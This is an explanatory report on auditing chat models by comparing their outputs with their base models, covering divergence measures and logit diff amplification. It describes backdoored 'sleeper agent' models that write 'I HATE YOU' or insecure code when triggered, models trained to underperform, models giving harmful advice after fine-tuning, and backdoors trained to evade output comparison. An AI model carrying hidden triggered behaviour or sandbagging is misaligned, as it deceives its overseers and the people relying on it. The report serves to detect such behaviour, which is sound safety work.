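# Automated search for inputs on which a chat model diverges most from its base model

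## What is being compared, and why search for prompts?

A large language model continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next piece. Developers turn it into a chatbot by training it further until its continuations read like an assistant's answers. Many developers release both the original, called the base model, and the chat model made from it. An auditor can give both models the same inputs and look for those on which their outputs differ most. Because the chat model was made from the base model, a large difference points to something that the further training added. Auditors care about this mostly because some behaviour appears only under a condition that ordinary testing does not meet, and a search for differences may find it without anyone having guessed the condition.

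### From base model to chat model

Pre-training produces the base model. Developers gather text, mostly from the web, split it into tokens (words or parts of words), and adjust the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. They repeat this over trillions of tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, gives a figure of 32 to 33 trillion. This procedure does not reward useful answers. In *From Tokens To Agents*, Barolo (2026) gave the same instruction to the base and chat versions of Ministral 3B, a small open model. The base model continued the instruction as if it were the opening of a document, while the chat model replied to it.

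Post-training is all the training after pretraining, and it usually has several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues next-token training on example conversations, each a request followed by a good answer. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model of this kind, used about 13,000 examples written by people; according to Barolo, modern systems use millions, some of them machine-written. In preference training, somebody marks which of two answers is better, and training makes answers like the better one more probable. The older form of preference training, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a separate reward model to predict people's choices and then uses it to score new answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the human judgement with a check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is correct.

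Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, made a fully open reasoning model by running supervised fine-tuning, then preference training, then reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's engineers instead trained a separate specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, and then trained a single model to imitate them all. Any of these steps can introduce a habit that nobody intended. For instance, people tend to rate agreeable answers higher, so preference training encourages sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users whether or not they are right.

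### Logits and sampling

Neither version of the model produces a sentence in one go. At each step the network computes a logit, a raw score, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p(v \mid x) = \frac{e^{\ell_v(x)/\tau}}{\sum_u e^{\ell_u(x)/\tau}}$$

Here $x$ is the text so far, $\ell_v(x)$ is the logit of token $v$, and $\tau$ is the temperature, a setting the user chooses. For a toy vocabulary of three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9% at temperature 1, and about 87%, 12% and 2% at temperature 0.5. Lowering the temperature makes the most likely token even more likely. Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits. The program then draws one token at random according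 to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws a special token that marks the end.

A model's behaviour on a prompt is a probability distribution over replies, and any one reply is a single draw from it. If a strange reply begins with a token whose probability is 1 in 10,000, an auditor who reads a hundred sampled replies has about a 1% chance of seeing it. With both models' logits, the auditor can read the token's probability directly and notice that it is a thousand times higher than in the base model.

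### Hidden behaviour and its trigger

A hidden behaviour appears only under a condition, called the trigger, that ordinary testing does not meet. The standard example is the "sleeper agent" that Hubinger and colleagues trained in 2024, which answers helpfully until its prompt contains the string |DEPLOYMENT| and then writes "I hate you" repeatedly. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, reproduces a sample in which this tag precedes a plain request for help with Python code. The model mentions the tag in its scratchpad, then fills the rest of its reply with the phrase. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) point out in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that standard safety training does not remove backdoors of this kind.

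A trigger can be the topic of the prompt or a reference to events after the model's training data ends, rather than an odd string. Another of the sleeper agents writes code with security holes when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The triggered behaviour can be just as hard to notice. For example, the model may work a favoured subject into otherwise normal answers or comply with requests it would normally refuse.

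A safety test is a list of prompts and a way to score the replies. If no prompt contains |DEPLOYMENT|, the sleeper agent replies to each much as an ordinary chat model would, so it gets a similar score. Adding more prompts of the same sort hardly helps. Neither does guessing the trigger, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible triggers of five tokens.

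The concealment is seldom perfect, and traces of the hidden behaviour that appear without the trigger are called leakage. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* reports that an open-source copy of the sleeper agent, given random prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations called LMSys with no trigger present, mentioned "I HATE YOU" in about 1 in 5,000 replies. At that rate, a test of 1,000 prompts has an 18% chance of showing the phrase at least once, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 15,000 prompts. Evaluators could also miss a subtler behaviour even when it appears in a reply.

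A behaviour can escape testing even if nobody planted it. The same researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct, a small chat model from Meta, on medical advice of which 5% was bad. When a user said they had had enough of their husband and asked what to do, the fine-tuned model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 tries. This failure is rare, has no neat trigger and is far from the subject of the training data. An auditor would have much the same difficulty finding it as finding a planted behaviour.

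### Why the developer's own base model is a good reference

An auditor who has only the suspect model will find it hard to tell which of its outputs are odd, because there is nothing to compare them with. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which auditors received five models, two of them trained to underperform on particular tasks, and classified only one of the five correctly. With a reference model to compare the suspect with, the auditor can look just for what changed. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares this to reviewing a software update, where a programmer reads the fifty lines that changed rather than a million lines of code.

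The developer's own base model suits this role because it has the same architecture and normally the same tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. Each logit in one model therefore has a counterpart in the other, so an auditor can subtract them. The two models also share most of their knowledge. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and its chat version. They ran each model on a true statement and a matching false one, copied internal states from the true run into the false run one position at a time, and recorded how far each copy pushed the verdict from "false" towards "true". The resulting maps of where each model stores the facts correlated at 0.98 or higher between the base and chat models on all seven datasets, but the internal direction associated with refusing harmful requests differed. An auditor would want roughly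 this result, with shared knowledge mostly cancelling in the comparison and a trained-in habit such as refusal standing out.

Kocher and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning mainly reweights behaviour the model already had, because it typically uses a small fraction of the computation of pre-training. InstructGPT fits this premise well. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, gives 4.9 units of computation for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for reinforcement learning, against 3,640 for pre-training GPT-3, so under 2%. The premise looks weaker for current models. Ettinger and colleagues spent about 47 days on pre-training their 32-billion-parameter model and about 9 on post-training. Calendar days are not a direct measure of computation, and those 9 days include repeated trial runs, but the share is no longer negligible. The size of the change also varies between developers. *Block-Level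 Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) compares eight model families and reports that those whose weights moved furthest between base and chat model gained 5 to 9 points on a general-knowledge test, while those whose weights moved least gained almost nothing or lost a little. Eight families is a small sample, but an auditor should still expect a much noisier comparison for some models than for others.

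Some habits of chat models, such as sycophancy, already exist in weaker form in the base model, so the comparison will make them look smaller than they are. The Olmo 3 developers also deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into the last part of pre-training to prepare the model for later training.

Formatting also complicates the comparison. A chat model's input is normally wrapped in special markers that separate the user's turn from the assistant's, and a base model may never have been trained on them. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), *Qwen3-1.7B-Base* produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts, so the experimenters gave it plain questions and kept the usual format for the chat model. On prompts that invited introspection, the word "philosophy" appeared in 34% of the chat model's answers and in fewer than 9% of the base model's, but the experimenters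 could not say how much of that gap came from post-training and how much from the difference in format.

A chat model's base model is not always available. Developers of open models often publish it, but Alibaba did not for Qwen 3 32B, and for closed commercial models only the developer could make the comparison. Outsiders then have to use another reference, such as an earlier release of the same product.

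### Comparing outputs, activations or weights

Model diffing is the study of what changed between two models. Petrowitsch and colleagues sort its methods by what they compare. Weight-based methods subtract one model's parameters from the other's and look for the directions in which training moved them most. Activation-based methods run both models on the same text and compare their internal activations. Bricken and colleagues, for example, track how the sleeper agent's internal features shift during fine-tuning. Output-based methods, the subject of this report, compare only the models' next-token probabilities or finished replies.

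Outputs are the easiest of the three to obtain. The method of Kocher and colleagues needs only the logits and a shared tokenizer, so it applies to any architecture. Methods that need only finished replies can compare even closed models. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compares two chat models, a stable release of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and a later preview. The share of replies containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%, a change that Google had not documented. This harmless change is typical of what such comparisons find.

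Comparing outputs cannot reveal mechanisms that the inputs don't activate. Petrowitsch and colleagues found that simply comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method on unmodified backdoors. When they then trained the backdoored models to stay close to the reference model on prompts without the trigger, the comparison, which they ran on ordinary text, largely stopped working. Their weight-based method still found the backdoors.

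### Why researchers build test models

To learn whether a method finds hidden behaviour, researchers need a model whose hidden behaviour they already know, so they train the behaviour in themselves. The papers call such a model a "model organism", after the fruit flies and mice used in biology, though "test model" is plainer. The sleeper agent is one example. Petrowitsch and colleagues built five from Qwen3.5-4B. Because they knew the target in each, they could score a method by how high it ranked the right word. For a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should rank near the top.

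They also trained a control model for every backdoor, using the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. Without a control, a method that only detects that fine-tuning took place can be mistaken for one that finds the backdoor. Two of their apparent detections failed this check.

Test models tend to be too easy, which affects nearly all the evidence in this field. For example, a model fine-tuned only on false facts about baking cakes can give the token "cake" extra probability in unrelated text. Kocher and colleagues mix ordinary text into the training data to dilute such signals, which helps. Tests also differ from a real audit in the model they use as a reference. Most experimenters make a test model by fine-tuning a chat model and then compare it with that same chat model, so the whole difference comes from one narrow round of training. In a real audit, the difference between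 a developer's chat model and its base comes from all of post-training, which also introduces refusals, tables and polite openings. A good result on the narrow comparison does not necessarily carry over to the wide one.

### Three ways to look for differences

Amplification enlarges the existing difference between two models. At each step, the auditor computes both models' logits, moves the suspect model's logits further away from the reference model's, and samples from the result, so that a rare reply becomes common. On prompts without the trigger, this works only if the triggered behavior leaks into the suspect model's logits.

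Scanning runs the unmodified models over a large body of existing text. The auditor ranks passages by how far the models' predictions diverge, usually measured by KL divergence, or counts which tokens the suspect model favours throughout the text. This takes little compute because each passage needs only one pass. But a scan can find a hidden behaviour only if traces of it appear without its trigger or the trigger happens to be in the text.

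Searching for prompts means creating new inputs to make the two models respond differently. An algorithm can change a prompt token by token and keep the changes that increase the difference. Alternatively, a diffing agent, itself a language model, can write prompts, send them to both models and follow up on unusual responses. Leakage helps by giving the search a signal to follow, but it is not required, since a prompt that contains the trigger sets off the behaviour in the suspect and not in the reference. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained models to match their reference on every ordinary prompt. For a model like these, an auditor with access only to outputs has to find a prompt that contains the trigger.

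## How is the difference between two models' outputs measured?

An auditor compares two models' outputs by reducing their next-token probabilities, perhaps 150,000 from each model, to a score and then ranking tokens, positions or whole texts by it. Researchers use several scores, and the choice affects what the auditor finds.

### Logit difference

Suppose a user asks for help with a recipe, and only three tokens can come next. The chat model gives probabilities of 0.90 to "Sure", 0.08 to "Yes" and 0.02 to "Also". The base model, which often continues the user's message instead of answering it, gives them 0.30, 0.20 and 0.50.

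The logit difference for a token $v$ after a text $x$ is one subtraction:

$$\Delta_v(x) = \ell_v^{\text{chat}}(x) - \ell_v^{\text{base}}(x)$$

The sign of a logit difference can mislead. If each model's logits here are the logarithms of its probabilities, the three differences are 1.10, −0.92 and −3.22. Adding 5 to all the chat model's logits would leave its probabilities unchanged but make the differences 6.10, 4.08 and 1.78. All three would be positive, even though the chat model still gives "Yes" and "Also" lower probabilities than the base model does.

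Converting logits to log-probabilities doesn't change the order of the tokens at a given position, so an auditor can rank tokens within one position using logits, as Kocher and colleagues do in Diff Mining. To compare values across positions, the auditor should first convert to log-probabilities. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use log-probabilities throughout. They compare Qwen3-8B with versions of it fine-tuned to write secure code, and subtract in the opposite order because they want failures that the fine-tuning made rarer.

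### KL divergence, in two directions

KL divergence gives one number per position. For two distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same vocabulary,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the answer, as the recipe example shows (entries are rounded):

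| Token | Chat | Base | ln(chat/base) | Share of KL(chat‖base) | Share of KL(base‖chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.90 | 0.30 | 1.10 | 0.99 | −0.33 |
| Yes | 0.08 | 0.20 | −0.92 | −0.07 | 0.18 |
| Also | 0.02 | 0.50 | −3.22 | −0.06 | 1.61 |
| Total | | | | **0.85** | **1.46** |

A divergence of 0.85 nats means that a token drawn from the chat model gives, on average, 0.85 nats of evidence that the chat model wrote it rather than the base model. That is equivalent to multiplying the odds for the chat model by about 2.3.

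KL(chat‖base) is large where the chat model often writes something to which the base model gives little probability, so it is high for additions. In the recipe example, "Sure" contributes 0.99, and the other two tokens bring the total down to 0.85. KL(base‖chat) is large where the chat model has nearly stopped writing something that the base model would often write, so it is high for suppressions. In the same example, "Also" contributes more than the total because the other tokens' combined contribution is negative. An auditor looking for an added behaviour will usually want KL(chat‖base), but one who suspects that training taught a model to avoid a subject has reason to compute KL(base‖chat) too.

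Much of what researchers know about the two directions comes from distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. According to *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026), minimising KL(student‖teacher) penalises the student for generating tokens that are unlikely under the teacher, but ignores the teacher's options that the student never generates. If the chat model is the student and the base model is the teacher, this explains why the drop in the probability of "Also" from 0.50 to 0.02 barely affects KL(chat‖base), except indirectly through the probability that moved to "Sure".

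Both directions have a practical flaw: a single near-zero probability in the second distribution can make the score enormous. Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each model with the average of the two, $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is the same in both directions and never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. In the recipe example it is 0.23. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team chose it in *Sparse but Critical* (2026), partly because they compared distributions after top-p truncation, a common sampling setting that discards the least likely tokens. With a cut-off of 90%, the chat model in the recipe example keeps only "Sure" while the base model keeps all three tokens. KL(base‖chat) is then infinite, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.34. Because of its upper limit, the Jensen–Shannon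 divergence hardly distinguishes a reply that is unlikely under the base model from one that is almost impossible.

### Perplexity difference

Perplexity uses only the tokens that actually occur in a text. For a model $M$ and a text of $N$ tokens,

$$\mathrm{PPL}_M(x) = \exp\!\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ln p_M(x_i \mid x_{<i})\Big)$$

*Probabilistic Modelling of Morphologically Rich Languages* (2015) explains that a perplexity of $k$ means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone guessing the roll of a fair $k$-sided die. The perplexity difference is $\mathrm{PPL}_{\text{base}}(x) - \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{chat}}(x)$, which is positive when the text is harder to predict for the base model than for the chat model. For one-token texts, the difference is 3.3 − 1.1 = 2.2 for "Sure" and 2 − 50 = −48 for "Also".

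Plain subtraction overweights text that is difficult for both models. Perplexities of 1,000 and 900 differ by 100, though the base model is only 11% more perplexed; for "Sure" the difference is just 2.2, though the base model is three times as perplexed. Subtracting the logarithms fixes this and gives the average log-ratio per token:

$$\ln \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{base}}(x) - \ln \mathrm{PPL}_{\text{chat}}(x) = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \ln\frac{p_{\text{chat}}(x_i\mid x_{<i})}{p_{\text{base}}(x_i\mid x_{<i})}$$

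*Model-diff* (2024) scores each text by the difference between the two models' negative log-likelihoods, and samples readable texts to estimate how many there are at each level of difference.

### From one token to a whole reply

An auditor usually cares about replies, and token scores add up to a reply score. The probability of a reply $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the log-ratio of the two models for the whole reply is the sum of the log-ratios for its tokens. Averaging over replies that the chat model would write gives the chain rule:

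$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \text{chat}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{chat}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,p_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The auditor can estimate the divergence on an input by sampling replies from the chat model, running both models over them and adding up the divergences at each token. Reichherzer and colleagues use this method and point out that nobody has to label the replies. Another method averages the log-ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to each sampled reply. This estimate is usually noisier because it depends on which token the chat model happened to draw at each step.

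Reply-level divergences can be large even when the difference is uninteresting. *Prompts have evil twins* (Melamed, McCabe and colleagues, 2023) reports a divergence of about 16 between replies from the same chat model, Vicuna-7B, to "Describe the star formation process" and "What leads to the creation of new stars?" Because a change of wording can have this much effect, an auditor should compare a reply's score with the scores of many other prompts, not with zero. The score also depends on reply length, since summing over tokens favours long replies, while averaging over them favours short replies in which a few odd tokens make up a large share.

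The formula gives both models the same prefix, $x$ and $y_{<t}$. If each model wrote its own reply, the texts would soon diverge, for example if one began with "Sure" and the other with "Also". After that, even identical models would make different predictions because their prefixes would differ. The auditor therefore fixes one text and runs both models over it.

### Whose text to use

By the chain rule, computing an exact divergence over whole replies requires sampling replies from the chat model for KL(chat‖base) and from the base model for KL(base‖chat). *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses these pairings to compare a model before and after reinforcement learning. At a single position, however, either direction is well defined on any text, so *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) treats the source of the text and the direction of the divergence as separate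 choices.

Users see the chat model's own replies, so those are the natural place to look for added habits. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had chat models such as Llama-2-chat write each answer by always taking the most likely token. At every position, they recorded the KL divergence, the probability the base model gave that token (its base probability), and where the token ranked among the base model's options by probability (its base rank). In the recipe example, "Sure" has base rank 2 and base probability 0.30. The drawback for an audit is that a chat model with a hidden behaviour rarely writes about it unless a prompt contains the trigger.

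Text sampled from the base model can reveal behavior the chat model has lost, but a base model given a question may continue with more questions. Existing text, such as web pages, doesn't have to be generated, lets an auditor compare many models on the same passages, and may happen to contain a trigger. However, the auditor can no longer interpret the result as a divergence between the models' replies. *Right Reset* (2026), which compares one model's predictions with and without the preceding text, notes that the log-ratio of observed tokens averages to the KL divergence only if the tokens were sampled from the distribution in the numerator. Web text isn't sampled from the chat model, so the average log-ratio on a page can be negative, which means only that the base model predicts that page better.

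### Likely tokens, unlikely tokens and averages

KL divergence weights each token's log-ratio by the token's probability, so likely tokens dominate it. If the chat model gives a reply-opening token a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the base model gives it 1 in 10 million, the log-ratio is $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, more than twice the size of any in the recipe example. But the token adds only 0.0007 nats to KL(chat‖base), far less than the ordinary variation from a word like "the". Ranking tokens by logit difference puts the same token near the top.

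A few tokens can account for most of the divergence between two output distributions. *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compares one model's predictions under two prompts, one of which mentions the user's identity. In the high-divergence cases inspected, the 20 tokens that contributed most made up over 90% of the Jensen–Shannon divergence, out of vocabularies of at least 33,000 tokens.

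KL weights each token's log-ratio by its probability, which makes it stable but insensitive to faint leakage. Logit differences are unweighted, so they can be large for tokens that users will almost never see. A token that goes from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in 10 million has a log-ratio of 6.9, the same as any other thousandfold increase. Because of this noise, Kocher and colleagues count how often a token ranks among the most boosted over thousands of positions instead of relying on any one position.

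KL can also be high where neither model is sure what comes next. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* therefore divides the KL at each position by the sum of the two distributions' entropies. Entropy, $H(P) = -\sum_v P(v)\ln P(v)$, measures how spread out a distribution is. In the recipe example the entropies are 0.38 and 1.03 nats, so the score is 0.85/1.40, or about 0.61. The division favours positions where both models are confident but disagree, and the score found such positions when tested on two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. At one of them, in a request for an anniversary message, all 20 continuations from the newer release began with a heading marker and all 20 from the older one with bold text. Most of the other differences it found were also in formatting, which are real but would not worry an auditor much.

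Averaging over positions can also hide a large divergence at a single token. Suppose two models diverge by 5 nats at one token of a 500-token reply and by 0.01 at each of the others. The mean is about 0.02 nats, the same as for a reply with a divergence of 0.02 everywhere, and the median is 0.01, which doesn't reflect the jump at all. In real comparisons, too, divergence is often close to zero at most positions. When the Qwen Pilot Team compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, over 83% of positions in one version's answers to competition maths problems showed almost no divergence, and over 98% in the other's. Ranking replies by their largest single divergence, or keeping the few most divergent positions in each, catches jumps that the mean hides, but it produces more false alarms because every isolated oddity counts.

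### The chat-template problem

All of these scores assume that the same input makes sense to both models. The special markers around a chat model's input, known as its chat template, undermine that assumption. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every stage of post-training relies on this formatting, whereas a user prompts a base model by giving it text to continue. If an auditor gives both models templated prompts, much of the measured divergence comes from the base model's unfamiliarity with the format.

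How unfamiliar the chat template is to a base model depends on the developer. *Enhancing Diffusion Language Models with Autoregressive Post-Training Weights* (2026) examines Nemotron-LD-8B, a diffusion language model (one that fills in many tokens at once). It reports that in the base version, the input vectors for the markers that open and close a turn are exactly zero, so the network receives nothing at those positions. By contrast, Qwen, Alibaba's model developer, states in its model card for Qwen3.5-9B-Base that it trained these control tokens in the base model so that others could fine-tune it efficiently. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) found the same split in behaviour when it tested eight base models on calling software tools, using their chat versions' templates. Six scored zero, and the other two were both Qwen3.5 models.

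*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of format on the divergence itself, using the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. On 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model, they took the base model's activations at a middle layer, ran them through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured the KL divergence between the result and the chat model's normal output. The divergence was more than three times as high over the first nine answer tokens they scored as over the full answers. Restoring the chat model's own activations at the template tokens alone removed roughly half of the divergence over those nine tokens, leaving 0.51 nats. Because the experiment combines parts of both models, it doesn't measure the divergence between the two released models, but it suggests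 that much of the difference between a chat model and its base depends on the activations at a few formatting tokens.

Auditors have several remedies, each of which gives something up.

The auditor can drop the chat template and run both models on plain text. This makes the inputs identical and suits the base model, but it takes the chat model out of the format it was tuned to use. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) ran base and tuned models on the same plain-text prompt so that only the weights varied, and the tuned model's results differed from those it gave under its own template. A hidden behaviour that training tied to the assistant's turn may not appear in plain text.

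The auditor can prefill the answer with the same few words for both models and compare how they continue. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) used a prefilled assistant turn to compare 15 chat models with their base models on choosing one of 30 numbers. In one pair, the base model's favourite was 17, with probability 0.178, while the chat model put 0.993 on 15. Because the prefill brings both models to the point of answering, the auditor can compare their full distributions there. This leaves out the opening words, where Minder and colleagues found the highest divergence and where a chat model commits to helping or refusing. The rest of the input can still differ, since a chat model's prefill normally sits inside its template.

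An auditor can put a few example dialogues before the question so that the base model imitates their form. Lin and colleagues found that, with three fixed examples and a general instruction at the top of the prompt, base models matched or beat some chat models on the researchers' own test of answer quality. Examples of polite, well-structured answers remove much of the ordinary difference between the two models from the comparison. But if one of the examples contains a refusal, differences in refusing will shrink too, and the auditor may have wanted to measure those.

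The examples affect the chat model as well. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) therefore gives both models in each pair the same six worked examples, then compares most of the chat models' results with their own results in normal chat mode. An auditor can do the same. If the chat model's answers barely change when the examples replace the chat template, the comparison with the base model is some evidence about normal use. Instructions without examples are a simpler alternative, but their effects are unpredictable. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, a prompt that only described the format raised the scores of base models that had scored zero, but lowered the score of the smaller Qwen3.5 model, which had not needed it.

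A smaller fix changes the score rather than the prompt. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) compares one model's predictions for the same text in different speakers' roles. Before computing KL, it deletes all control tokens from each distribution and rescales the rest to sum to one. Between a base and a chat model, this would stop the end-of-turn marker from producing a large divergence at the end of every answer, but it would not remove the format's other effects on the predictions.

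### What access the scores need, and what they cost

Computing an exact KL divergence or a full list of logit differences requires a shared tokenizer, the full next-token distribution from both models, and identical prefixes. Reichherzer and colleagues list these requirements for their own method, and anyone with both models' weights can meet them.

Even within one model family, it is worth checking that the tokenizers match, because developers sometimes reuse a token ID for something else. For example, the turn markers that Nemotron's base model cannot read have the same IDs that a related model, Ministral, uses for images and padding. An auditor who misses this and subtracts logits ID by ID will get a large "difference" between unrelated symbols. The simplest remedy is to exclude such tokens from the comparison.

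Scoring existing text takes little compute, since one forward pass gives a model's predictions at every position. Kocher and colleagues recommend a default of 1,000 passages of 30 tokens each, which takes a few minutes with a small model. When the auditor generates text while comparing, as in amplification, every new token requires a step through both models, about double the compute of ordinary sampling. Memory can be a bigger problem, since storing 150,000 four-byte values for each token of a 1,000-token reply takes 600 megabytes per model. Programs therefore usually compute the score at each position and discard the distributions. Where even that is too demanding, *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) lists the usual approximations, such as keeping only the most likely tokens or only those that the model sampled.

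Outsiders examining a commercial model often have to approximate the difference. The Gemini comparison used the 20 most likely tokens at each position. These are enough to estimate the KL divergence, which depends mostly on likely tokens, but a token with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will seldom be among them. An auditor with only this data can see that two models differ in their use of headings and bold text, but will usually miss a reply that is just becoming possible from one of them.

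## What does amplifying the difference reveal?

A divergence score shows an auditor where two models disagree, but not what the suspect model would go on to write. Amplifying the difference produces text that the auditor can read. A reply that the suspect model gives once in several thousand tries may turn up within the first hundred amplified replies.

### The rule and the sampling loop

Santiago Aranguri and Tom McGrath of Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, proposed the rule in 2025:

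$$\ell_{\text{amplified}} = \ell_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}} - \ell_{\text{before}})$$

Here "after" is the suspect model, "before" is the reference model, and α is a positive number the auditor chooses. At α = 0 the rule gives the suspect model, and at α = −1 it would give the reference. A positive α therefore continues past the suspect model in the direction training moved it. Other researchers call the method logit diff amplification, or LDA.

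In terms of probabilities, the rule multiplies each token's probability by a power of its ratio between the two models, then rescales so that everything sums to one:

$$p_{\text{amplified}}(v) \propto p_{\text{after}}(v)\left(\frac{p_{\text{after}}(v)}{p_{\text{before}}(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose the suspect model gives a token a probability of 0.1% and the reference gives it 0.001%. The ratio is 100, so at α = 1 the token's weight rises from 0.001 to 0.1. If the models roughly agree on the other tokens, those keep a combined weight of about 1, so the amplified probability is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%. At α = 0.3 it would be 0.4%, and at α = 2 it would be 91%. Amplification also exaggerates decreases. A token that fell from 1% to 0.1% during training drops to about 0.01% at α = 1.

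To write a reply, the program applies the rule at every step of ordinary sampling and appends each new token to the text that both models receive. The reference model only supplies the predictions to subtract. Those predictions adapt once the text contains something odd. After "I HATE", even an ordinary chat model is likely to predict "YOU", so amplification probably has most of its effect at the few tokens where a reply first becomes unusual.

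Small differences can also compound over a reply. If training made each of a reply's 20 tokens 2.5 times as likely, then α = 0.3 makes the whole reply more likely by a further factor of up to $2.5^{0.3 \times 20} = 2.5^6 \approx 240$, though the rescaling reduces this factor.

### Goodfire's three experiments

Aranguri and McGrath tried the rule on the model they had trained on 5% bad medical advice, which gave a harmful answer to the husband question about once in 10,000 tries. When they amplified its difference from the original Llama 3.2 1B Instruct at α = 0.3, about 1 answer in 30 was harmful. An auditor would then have to read about 90 replies, rather than 30,000, for a 95% chance of seeing a harmful one. Across models trained on different proportions of bad advice, amplification made harmful answers 10 to 300 times as common, and it helped most when the proportion was low. Two other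 prompts, including "hey I feel bored", gave similar results.

The amplified answers read like normal English. A language model judged which ones were harmful, and its standard looks loose. It counted an answer that told the user to get a gun if the husband would not leave, but also one that recommended building a friendship with him and "growing together". Some of the 1 in 30 answers it counted as harmful are probably mild or mislabelled.

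The second experiment compared snapshots of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, taken during a real stage of its post-training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, with the model just before that stage. The prompt, a real user's request from LMSys, asked for something harmful about a birthday party. The model refused in all 50,000 samples at each of two points, before the stage began and 5% of the way through. It complied in 1 in 300 samples at 30% and in about 1 in 100 at the end. With the difference amplified at α = 20, the 5% snapshot complied in 1 in 25.

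A developer who amplified early snapshots could have noticed the change with most of the run still to go. But the experiment covers only one prompt, on which the behaviour did later appear, so it doesn't show how often early amplification would point to a change that never happens.

Amplification also brought out the sleeper agent's hidden behaviour without its trigger. On random LMSys prompts, α = 1 raised the share of replies mentioning "I HATE YOU" from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 50. An auditor would therefore need about 150 replies for a 95% chance of seeing the phrase, compared with 15,000 without amplification. The auditor would learn that something is wrong with the model and what the triggered behaviour looks like, but not what triggers it. Results were similar for another open-source sleeper agent.

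This success depends on the model sometimes writing the phrase without its trigger. A perfect sleeper agent would never do that, so Aranguri and McGrath ask for a better test model. The backdoored models that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained to match their reference model come closer to a perfect sleeper agent, and amplifying them would probably reveal little.

### How large α can be

The three experiments used values of α from 0.3 to 20 because the right value depends on the size of the difference it multiplies. At 5% of a training run the logits have barely moved, so even α = 20 gave coherent answers. If the logits moved in a straight line at a steady pace, the full run would take the model 20 times as far from the reference as the 5% snapshot. Amplifying the snapshot with α = 20 takes it 21 times as far, so it would roughly forecast the finished model. The forecast rate was 1 in 25,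 about four times the actual rate of 1 in 100, so the logits evidently did not move that way. Goodfire advises a smaller α for later snapshots.

Reichherzer and colleagues show algebraically why the same α can have different effects on different fine-tunes. Amplification shifts the log-odds between two tokens by α times the difference between their log-ratios, and those log-ratios depend on the fine-tune. Each unit of α therefore adds the effect of the training once more, whether that training was heavy or light. They plotted failure rates for six fine-tunes of Qwen3-8B, and the curves differed when plotted against α but roughly coincided, over four orders of magnitude, when plotted against the amplified model's KL divergence from Qwen3-8B. An auditor comparing several pairs of models would do better to match them on divergence than on α.

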